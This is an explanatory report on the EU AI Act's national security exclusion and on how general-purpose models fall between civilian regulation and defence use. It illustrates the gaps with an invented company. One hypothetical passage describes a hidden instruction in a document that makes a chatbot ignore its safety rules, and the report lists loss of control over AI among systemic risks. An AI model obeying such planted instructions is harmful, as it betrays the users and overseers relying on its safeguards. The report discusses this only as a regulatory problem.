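# General-purpose AI models between civilian regulation and national security exemptions

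## What does it mean for a model to fall between civilian law and national security?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The same model may answer a student's questions, summarise witness statements for a police force and sort intelligence reports for an army. Civilian AI laws cover some of these uses and leave out others. The best-known of these laws, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, has a national security exclusion, a clause that takes national security and defence activity out of the law's scope. Each state decides how to govern the excluded uses, and states publish little of what they decide. A model falls between civilian law and national security when it is used in both domains at once and no authority oversees all of its uses.

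### Models, systems and who answers for them

Legal duties depend on the difference between an "AI model" and an "AI system", though people use the terms loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, then proposed a distinction for today's neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights) and its architecture, the design that determines how those numbers combine. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that receives requests and returns results. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a system, and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it.

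EU lawmakers drew much the same line. Under *Recital 97* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Act regulates the two separately, though its list of definitions, *Article 3* (European Commission), covers "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". The Act also puts extra safety duties on systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models that are unusually capable or were trained with an unusually large amount of computing. Lawmakers defined systemic risk partly as risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's maker to everyone who builds on the model or uses it.

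Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Public bodies can be either. A police force that buys a finished tool is a deployer, while one that commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

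A dispute in Italy shows why the line matters. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban and the remedy applied to the service, whereas the data may already have become embedded in the model. Any other product built on the same weights would have carried whatever data the model had retained.

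### Why law keeps civilian products and defence apart

Technology has long served both civilians and armies. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* defines dual-use items as items, including software, with both civil and military uses. (In biology, "dual-use" usually describes research that can do both good and harm.) Stanford Law School's *The EU Space Act* gives the example of GPS, which serves civilian navigation and also guides missiles. Governments have nonetheless kept civilian product law from applying to their armed forces, mainly on grounds of sovereignty, secrecy and the laws of war.

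In the EU, the national security exemption rests first on sovereignty, because member states never gave the Union power over national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves it as the "sole responsibility of each Member State", so an EU law on AI products does not, at least on paper, cover it. This argument concerns who may make the rules and gives no reason to think that a military chatbot needs fewer of them.

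The case for secrecy is more practical, because regulators normally work by demanding documents, and a document describing how an army picks targets is useful to the enemy. Under *Article 346* (2016) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The state itself makes that judgement in the first instance.

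The Act's *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activity. This is persuasive for a targeting tool, since consumer-safety rules offer little guidance on when a soldier may shoot. It is much less persuasive for software a defence ministry uses to draft letters or screen job applicants.

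Lawmakers who separate civilian law from national security need a test for which one applies, and the history of aviation suggests that a test based on technical features won't last. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany any military air force in 1919, so the victors had to distinguish military aeroplanes from commercial ones. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), a paper by the staff of the UN's civil aviation agency, reports that three expert committees in Paris, Geneva and Washington independently concluded that nobody could block the conversion of civil aviation to military purposes without also holding civil aviation back. The Allies' Supreme War Council insisted on rules anyway, and the resulting Nine Rules of 1922 classified aircraft by engine size, speed, useful load and similar features. Many civil aircraft met the criteria for military aircraft, and the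 rules fell out of use.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, classifies aircraft by use instead. An aircraft in military, customs or police service is a state aircraft and outside the treaty, whatever its registration and whoever owns it. The international pilots' federation complained repeatedly that states applied this test inconsistently, and ICAO staff described flights that set out as civil but, on closer examination, looked like state flights.

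The AI Act's scope also depends on use, but the Act treats policing as civilian. Its definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and a contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, warns that public security and national security are hard to tell apart in practice. A police unit that tracks suspected terrorists could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

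### Why a general-purpose model strains the separation

A general-purpose model is a set of numbers that its maker trains once and can then copy for any number of customers, so it can be in civilian, police and military use at the same time. An aeroplane makes only one flight at a time, so a lawyer can at least ask what that flight is for.

Moving a model from one use to another also takes little work. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) notes that a model for medical diagnosis could assist with battlefield triage, and one that handles customer support could analyse intelligence. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, borrows two measures from the study of arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. Integration is how deeply both sectors have built the technology into their work. Technologies with low distinguishability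 and high integration are the hardest to monitor, and Hickey places general-purpose models roughly in this group, but notes that the degree varies by stage of development. Hickey worries that rival states will misread each other and escalate. Low distinguishability is also a problem for a domestic regulator, because inspecting a model's weights would not reveal which customers the model serves.

The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for an AI *system*, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works for a product that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to describe, which is why it falls under the Act's definition of such models. The law therefore sorts products by purpose, even though much of what can go wrong comes from the underlying model's weights, which have no specific purpose.

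Dangerous capabilities also carry over from civilian to national security uses. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can do so for a hobbyist or an intelligence service, unless someone trains the skill out or adds a filter. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, records participants' concern that nobody can keep personal information out of the surveillance and targeting capabilities of commercial models. They were describing a risk rather than reporting a measured harm, but the problem is the same as in the Italian case, with higher stakes and no data protection authority to intervene.

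Some faults, though, lie outside the weights. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, it faulted the application rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the behaviour. According to Sun and colleagues, the boundary between model and system determined who was to blame. Such a fault is confined to the product. Further training can also weaken a flaw or introduce a new one, so a defect in one version is a strong reason to check the others but does not prove that they share it.

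Technology also moves from military to civilian use. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who argues that checking technology when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data or what they assumed. Companies may also try to set their own limits, as the US developer Anthropic did when it resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards from its models.

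### One company, four versions

An invented company, Tarnholm, makes these problems easier to follow. Tarnholm is based in the EU and trains one large general-purpose model, powerful enough to count as a systemic-risk model. Four versions come out of that work:

- **The public version** is a chatbot that anyone can use, and other businesses can pay to build on the model.
- **The police version** has the same weights inside a tool that searches case files. Tarnholm builds the tool and is its provider; the police force is the deployer.
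- **The defence version** starts from the same weights. Tarnholm trains them further on military material and installs the result on the defence ministry's own computers.
- **The internal version** is stronger than the rest and not for sale. Tarnholm's staff use it for research and for writing code.

The defence version closely resembles a real case. On 8 January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving the forces and affiliated bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, access to the models, software and services of the French developer Mistral AI (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026). The journalist Leo Marchandon quoted Mistral as promising to run its products on France's own infrastructure, with "full control over critical data and technologies", and to fine-tune models, or train them further for a particular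 job. That control appeals to the ministry, but it also suggests that a supplier in Mistral's position may see little of what happens after delivery.

The internal version has the least certain legal status. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, confirms that the July 2026 amendments kept this rule. Recital 97 would also exempt a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, systemic-risk models should "always be subject" to their duties. If Tarnholm's engineers use the internal version to write the public chatbot's code, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the Act applies to that version.

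### Three gaps that go by one name

Critics tend to group three different failures in the oversight of such models under the term "the gap", but a remedy for one may do nothing to fix another.

The AI Act does not govern the defence ministry's system, so if the ministry has written no AI rules of its own, no AI-specific rule applies, and the remedy is to write one. Such a gap is hard to confirm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of mid-sized AI powers, left out defence and national security because the instruments there are often unpublished, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards already bind defence systems in practice. He may well be right, but standards written for military equipment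 in general may not address faults specific to general-purpose models.

In other cases a rule applies, but its supervisor cannot see how the model is used. Suppose the law requires Tarnholm to keep assessing its model's risks after release. The defence version fails during an exercise, and the ministry classifies the report. Tarnholm may never hear of the failure, and if it does, secrecy law may forbid it to tell the AI Office. The state can also invoke Article 346 to withhold the report. The duty still applies, but the AI Office can judge Tarnholm's compliance only by what happens in civilian use. Another duty on Tarnholm would not help, but giving someone a security clearance and a right of access might.

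The remaining failure is that two authorities both act and neither answers for the whole. It can arise without any soldiers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the AI Office alone supervises providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions. Outside customers who deploy those systems stay under national authorities. For the police version, then, the AI Office supervises Tarnholm and a national authority supervises the police force. If the force builds its own tool on Tarnholm's model, the AI Office keeps the model and the national authority takes the tool as well. (For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, several kinds of police work among them, the main duties do not start until 2 December 2027, so part of this arrangement has little to enforce yet.)

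The lawmakers who amended the AI Act saw the danger of divided supervision and required the authorities to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it and expect an answer within four months. But this arrangement covers only the bodies that apply the AI Act, which do not include a defence ministry using an excluded system. No body oversees both sides, either. Besliu found that no single EU institution has authority to track AI systems from EU-funded defence projects once the projects end, and Gambula doubts that one could, given the limits set by national sovereignty. The remedy for divided supervision would be to give some body the job of combining information from both sides, rather than to give either authority more power over its own part.

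A single flaw can involve all three. Suppose a researcher discovers that a hidden instruction in a document makes Tarnholm's public chatbot ignore its safety rules. The AI Office asks Tarnholm about the model. A national authority asks the police force about its tool, which reads documents seized from suspects, some of whom would want to exploit the flaw. The defence ministry tests its own version, finds that the extra training did not remove the flaw, and classifies the result. Tarnholm's engineers also find the flaw in the internal version, and the company's lawyers are not sure that it has to tell anyone.

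## What does the EU AI Act exclude, and how far does the exclusion reach?

The EU AI Act's national security exclusion is Article 2(3), one paragraph of the article that sets the law's scope. Most of the exclusion's practical consequences come from the second of its three sentences.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under the opening sentence of the exclusion, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a state has entrusted with the work. This mostly restates the treaty and would not help a company work out whether the Act covers a particular product.

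The company would turn to the second sentence for that, which excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or ...". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved.

The phrase "where and in so far" limits the exclusion to a particular supply or use of a system, and the Act still applies to the system otherwise. Suppose an army officer uses the public chatbot made by Tarnholm, the invented company from the previous section, to plan a supply convoy. That use falls outside the Act, but Tarnholm still has its usual duties as the chatbot's provider.

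"Exclusively" narrows the exclusion further. A company that sells one system both for defence and for another purpose cannot take it out of the Act. The word fits awkwardly with "in so far", though, because nearly any use looks exclusively military if it is defined narrowly enough. Recital 24, the part of the preamble that explains the exclusion, first states the rule without "exclusively". A recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the "exclusively" requirement still applies.

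The exclusion does not depend on the type of entity, so a private contractor that analyses satellite images for an intelligence service gets the same exclusion as the service would. Nor is a defence ministry exempt just because it is a defence ministry. To exempt an AI tool that screens applicants for accounting jobs, it would have to argue that hiring accountants is a defence purpose. That argument might well succeed, since the Act does not define "defence purpose".

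The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation in The Hague, complained of this vagueness in an early draft of the Act. In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, it asked whether an army that used face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be acting for a "military purpose". The final text leaves this open. Recital 24 counts humanitarian work among the purposes that bring a system back under the Act, but it does not address humanitarian work by soldiers.

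The third sentence excludes systems abroad when their output serves only military, defence or national security purposes. The Act normally covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use their systems' output, so without this exception, an American company that ran an analysis tool at home and sent the results to a European army would have to follow the Act.

Both sentences mention only AI systems, so excluding a system from the Act does not by itself determine whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model inside it.

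### Systems that change sides

Many systems will not spend their whole lives on one side of the line. Recital 24 therefore covers systems that cross it.

The Act does not cover an army's use of a system that a company sold for civilian or police work. If the defence ministry bought Tarnholm's police tool off the shelf and ran it on captured documents, the ministry would have no obligations under the Act as a deployer.

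If a company sells one system for both excluded and ordinary purposes, the system falls under the Act and the provider must make it comply. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, for both law enforcement and national security. An intelligence agency can still use that system to gather intelligence without following the Act's rules on use. The public then loses safeguards that depend on the user, such as the prior authorisation that police need for live face recognition in public places, even though the product was built to civilian standards.

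A defence system comes under the Act if someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. The user then has to ensure that it complies and, according to the European Commission, has to verify this before using it that way. So if the defence ministry lent its version of Tarnholm's model to the police for a week to search suspects' files before a summit, the police would be responsible for its compliance.

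Tarnholm could sell the same compliant system to civilian and defence customers. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou therefore goes a little too far in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), which infers that developers who supply both will have to build at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. But only a separate defence product would be exempt from the Act's duties on systems, so a company with a large defence contract has a reason to split its range. Vogiatzoglou doubts that splitting a range to avoid the Act would be worthwhile, partly because the Act's technical requirements are so basic.

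Whether the Article 2(3) exclusion covers Tarnholm's internal version can depend on what engineers use it for, even if it never leaves the company. Writing code for the public chatbot has no defence purpose, so the exclusion does not apply. When the engineers use it to write code for the ministry, Tarnholm is a private company doing defence work, and the exclusion plausibly covers that use.

### How the exclusion grew

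The exclusion in the Commission's April 2021 proposal was one sentence long. It covered systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. According to ECNL, the proposal's preamble further limited the exclusion to uses that fell under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, added the national security exclusion to the text. In the second half of 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted a compromise that excluded systems for "military or national security purposes". The governments agreed a common position a year later, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records an explicit exclusion for national security, defence and military purposes. Agence Europe's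 *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exclusion to the wishes of "a number of Member States". According to *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), by the think tank CFG, France led the effort to widen it, with support from Italy and Sweden, so that activities such as AI surveillance in public spaces would stay outside the Act whenever a government invoked national security.

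A later paper with the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets the competing drafts side by side. The governments had deleted "exclusively", which would have made it easier for mixed systems to qualify for the exclusion, and had added the phrase about any type of entity. The European Parliament had proposed no text of its own for the paragraph. To reach a deal, the presidency asked governments in September 2023 whether they could accept a "minor alignment" with the Data Act, another EU law that negotiators had already agreed on. The presidency's draft would have limited the exclusion to entities "entrusted by the Member States" with security tasks.

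The final text combines these drafts. It restores "exclusively" from the Commission's proposal. It also keeps the requirement that a state have entrusted the entity with its task, but only in the opening sentence about powers. The second sentence keeps the Council's broader wording, so a start-up that builds a targeting tool on its own initiative, hoping to sell it to armies, needs no government mandate to fall outside the Act. ECNL had asked about this case in its comments on the early draft.

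Governments also had a legal reason for insisting that the exclusion cover private companies. Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to a 2021 draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, in which member states were responding to a court defeat the year before.

### The Court of Justice on national security

That defeat was *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The case concerned national laws that required telecoms companies to store customers' data for security purposes. Governments relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. The judges accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests, but held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by adopting a measure in the name of national security.

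Under the ruling, the exception covers a state agency acting alone, for example by intercepting messages with its own equipment. If the state instead imposes obligations on private firms in a field that EU law already covers, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure.

Vogiatzoglou therefore argues that the AI Act's exclusion is open to challenge. The Court limited the exception to purely governmental activity, but Article 2(3) extends it to any entity, including private companies. The Court's case law on the treaties ranks above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act, so the case law prevails if the two conflict.

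The argument's weak point is that the judges in 2020 held only that the treaty did not stop an older directive on privacy in electronic communications from applying. They did not hold that EU lawmakers must regulate everything the treaty allows them to. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, conclude more modestly that the treaty did not *require* the Act to exempt national security. On that view, the exclusion was a political choice and may be lawful.

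A challenger might do better to accept the exclusion and dispute its scope. The Court has long insisted that security exceptions be read strictly, and it could interpret "national security" and "exclusively" narrowly without striking anything down. As of December 2024, when Vogiatzoglou wrote, nobody had brought such a case.

The 2020 ruling applies more clearly to data protection law, which also excludes national security, but only within the Court's limits. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when an intelligence service feeds an excluded AI system with records that a phone company or police force originally collected. This covers a good deal of surveillance, but not tools that handle no personal data or only the data of people outside the EU. Data protection law is also a poor substitute for safety testing.

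### National security or public security?

The exclusion covers national security but not public security. The Court's definition, which the European Commission repeats in its guidelines, centres on protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". National security includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, but not road safety or the administration of justice.

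EU law defines public security in terms very similar to those used for national security. Vogiatzoglou quotes an EU data regulation under which public security presupposes a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat affecting one of the fundamental interests of society". Terrorism and cyberattacks can fall under either category.

The Court distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security by their nature, seriousness and specific circumstances. A threat to national security differs from the "general and permanent risk" of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security. Vogiatzoglou takes this to mean that a national security threat is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a public security threat is always in the background, though nobody has specified the difference in weeks or months.

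A court can apply such a test after the event, when it knows what the threat was, but a provider has to classify its product before selling it, when there is no threat to examine. Suppose Tarnholm builds a tool that searches seized phones for signs of bomb-making. Before any specific threat is known, officers run it on the phones of people on a watch list, which looks like public security. Then an informant reports a planned attack on parliament, and officers run the same tool on the same phones, which looks like national security. ECNL observes that developers will not distinguish between a tool for investigating organised drug crime and one for investigating a bomb threat.

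A provider unsure whether a tool's purpose falls under the exclusion can safely treat it as serving both national security and other purposes, and make it comply with the Act. The uncertainty is more troubling when an authority uses the tool. The national security label determines whether the Act's rules on use apply, and the authority that chooses the label is often the one that would have to follow those rules. ECNL warns of this using the example of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally for national security, but authorities allegedly also used and abused it in ordinary law enforcement.

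### The Commission's guidelines and the 2026 amendments

The European Commission tried to limit this kind of relabelling in its guidelines of February 2025. It holds that the exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not on who uses it. The Act applies whenever police use AI to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or to guard against threats to public security. It also applies to the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on how the Act is interpreted.

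The exclusion has its sharpest effect on the Act's prohibited practices. The Act restricts live face recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or averting a terrorist attack. An intelligence agency, or a private company working for one, can run the same system for national security without those limits. In its comments on the draft, ECNL warned that governments could revive prohibited systems by giving them a national security purpose.

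CFG gives an example of a product that can fall inside or outside the Act depending on its use. Europol, Frontex, French intelligence and several German state police forces use Gotham, a data analysis platform from the US company Palantir. CFG states that the Act does not apply when these agencies invoke national security. This contradicts the Commission's reading that Europol and Frontex cannot use the exclusion. French intelligence can use it, but the German police normally cannot unless they are carrying out a national security task for the state.

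The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but did not change the exclusion in Article 2(3). It changed two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, on product safety law and data protection. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). CFG had judged that spring that the Act was unlikely to be extended to defence or national security, given the political mood in favour of lighter regulation.

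A defence system that moves into police work will often count as high-risk under the Act, but lawmakers postponed the main high-risk duties for such uses to December 2027. Until then, a police force that borrows a military system must follow the Act's prohibitions, which took effect in February 2025, but few of its quality requirements.

### Should the Act have covered national security?

The critics' best argument is that the Act regulates products, not security policy. ECNL calls its requirements "very basic" and says they mostly ensure that systems are accurate, robust and secure and work as specified. A government that must build its surveillance tools to that standard can still decide whom to watch. Without the standard, agencies may use unreliable software where mistakes do the most harm. Constantino and van der Linden imagine an AI tool that searches public sources for an intelligence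 service and flags the wrong person, who then faces surveillance and perhaps a wrongful prosecution.

ECNL proposed narrowing the exclusion. Its amendment, which EDRi and several other groups endorsed, would have kept an exclusion for military operations under the EU's foreign and security policy. It would have allowed national security exemptions only where they were strictly necessary and proportionate and did not displace other EU law.

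Defenders of the exclusion first cite the limits of the EU's legal powers. Every government in the Council backed the 2022 text, and member states might have challenged the Act in court if it had covered intelligence work. Defenders can also argue that the exclusion protects secrecy, because the technical documentation the Act requires for high-risk systems could reveal what an intelligence service is able to find.

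Constantino and van der Linden argue that national rules may already provide the safeguards that the Act would. They cite the Dutch intelligence law of 2017, which requires the intelligence services to ensure the accuracy, completeness and quality of their data and to use trustworthy algorithmic models. One could argue that these duties match the Act's provisions on human oversight and accuracy, in which case the Act would add little. Defence equipment also has to pass procurement and certification checks.

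The Dutch example shows that a state can write such rules, but it offers little evidence about states that have not, and Constantino and van der Linden also ask about countries whose intelligence services have questionable records. Sovereignty determines only who may write the rules. The secrecy argument is stronger, though it mainly concerns who may inspect a system. A government could require its agencies to meet the same accuracy standards and have an inspector with a security clearance check that they do.

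### When military systems enter civilian life

Defenders can also reply that the Act applies to a military system as soon as someone uses it for civilian purposes, which in principle closes the loophole. Gambula, of Lexify, told Besliu that even brief civilian use brings a system under the Act.

In practice, the check comes only after the system is built, because a purely military system does not go through the Act's conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that the developers of such a system may have trained it on classified data, data collected without consent or data skewed by military operations. Under the European Parliament and Council's amended text, training data for high-risk systems must meet set quality criteria. A police force that later takes over the system cannot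 change the data it was trained on and may not have the clearance to find out what it was.

The police force would probably take on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The system would also need the "CE" mark that shows a product conforms to EU rules, and Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees that this will happen. The 2026 amendments help a little by specifying what the original provider must give the new one, including technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and a defence supplier could include that condition in every contract. It is also unclear whether the duty applies to a supplier whose system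 was outside the Act's scope when delivered.

Ajanovic, of EDRi, argues that the problem starts earlier, in the design. He told Besliu that military systems treat people as potential threats and continue to do so when the customer changes. He added that authorities routinely monitor street activists with surveillance tools built to detect terrorism.

The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Slijper cites face recognition from Clearview AI, which reportedly works closely with US immigration enforcement, and from Corsight, which Israeli military intelligence has used alongside Google Photos to help identify potential targets. These cases show how readily such technology circulates, but Google Photos is a consumer product that was put to military use, whereas Slijper fears military technology moving into civilian use.

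The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for military research, offers a more direct test. Besliu looked at two of its projects. FaRADAI, a €18 million project that includes the German company Hensoldt, develops AI that adapts to military settings where data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by Spain's Indra, automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also have products that could serve civilians. Indra aims its IndraMind system at defence operations and at modernising civil infrastructure. Hensoldt makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, but says it has not deployed the computers or sensors for civilian purposes.

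Besliu found no case of a system from either project reaching civilian users. Neither company explained what internal controls keep data and tools from military projects out of its civilian products. The Commission told her that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". Gambula suggested that national authorities could adopt European frameworks for defence standards as a common baseline, but each member state would decide whether to do so.

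## Do the Act's duties on general-purpose models still apply when a model is used by the military?

A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties under the AI Act if a military also starts using the model. The law is much less clear about models supplied only to defence customers. Article 2(3), the national security exclusion, covers "AI systems" and does not mention models, while the duties in Chapter V fall on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. No court has ruled on whether those duties apply when every customer is a military, and the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models have no section on defence.

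### Systems, models and the wording of Article 2

Article 2 of the EU AI Act has two exclusions for research, and both cover "AI systems or AI models". One is for systems or models that serve only scientific research, and the other is for research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. If lawmakers had wanted to exempt military models, they could have added "or AI models" to the national security exclusion as well.

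Article 2 also excludes most AI systems released under free and open-source licences, again without mentioning models. Chapter V has a separate, narrower exemption for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it exempts providers from some documentation duties but not from the copyright duties, and it does not cover systemic-risk models. Lawmakers would probably not have needed a separate exemption for models if excluding a system also excluded the model inside it.

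### Two readings of a model sold only to armies

Suppose Tarnholm trains a new model from scratch and sells it only to the defence ministry.

On one reading, Chapter V applies in full, because the exclusion removes the ministry's system from the Act but not the model. Tarnholm placed the model on the market by supplying it for use in the EU as part of its business. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Under Recital 97, the rules for models should apply even when the model forms part of a system.

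On the other reading, the model falls outside the Act along with the system. Under the opening sentence of Article 2(3), the Act must not affect member states' powers over national security, but Chapter V would require Tarnholm to publish a summary of the data used to train a secret military model. Recital 97 can also support this reading. It provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system, the duties for models continue "in addition to those for AI systems", and an excluded system has no such duties. A ministry will rarely buy a model's weights alone, so it would be odd if the exclusion covered the system it bought but not the system's main component. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) also notes that the line between a model and a system is legally uncertain. The exclusion may leave out models by accident, since it goes back to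 the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models.

The first reading fits the text better. The opening sentence protects the powers of states, and requiring Tarnholm to secure its weights against theft does not determine whom a ministry watches or what it buys. Secrecy is a real problem, but much more so for some duties than for others. A court could uphold the duties and let the state withhold whatever information Article 346 of the EU treaty protects. This is only a prediction, since nobody has brought such a case and the Commission may not want to.

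Some military models fall outside Chapter V on either reading. If the ministry trains a model and keeps it, nobody has supplied it commercially, so it has no provider. A model that only spots vehicles in satellite images isn't general-purpose, however large it is. Under the European Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that passes this test still isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

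### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model what they need to know about it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

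Companies that provide systemic-risk models have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's test for general-purpose models. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, they may have to do this before training is complete. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

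A company can contest the classification by showing that its model is much less capable than the computing used to train it suggests, though its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with dangerous capabilities still poses systemic risks even with good safeguards, and the provider must keep managing those risks. By the same logic, Tarnholm could not get its model reclassified on the grounds that it runs in a locked room at the ministry.

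The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control over the AI. A military customer may be paying for a model's capacity for cyber offence, and Tarnholm would then have a duty under the Act to reduce a risk that its contract requires it to increase.

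Most large developers show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with a chapter on safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the code, a company goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. It also writes a Model Report for the AI Office, which must cover how the company has used the model and expects it to be used, and which versions are on the market or in use, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations" (quoted in Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). On its face, this would include a defence version that refuses fewer requests than the public one.

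Some of the usual precautions do not work when a model runs on a ministry's own computers. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, mentions vetting users, monitoring for misuse and offering a model only through an API, an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The ministry can vet its own users, but once it has a copy of the weights, Tarnholm can no longer monitor how they use the model.

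### What the AI Office can do about a breach

The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate. In the spring of 2026, EU institutions were pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. The company declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency about the model's cyber risks, reportedly because of short notice. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that once the Office's enforcement powers started, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

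Those powers started on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) and other news reports. If Tarnholm's turnover were €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

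So far, the Commission is known to have used these powers only to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and says providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their heavier duties. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Dozens of companies received them, according to the headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

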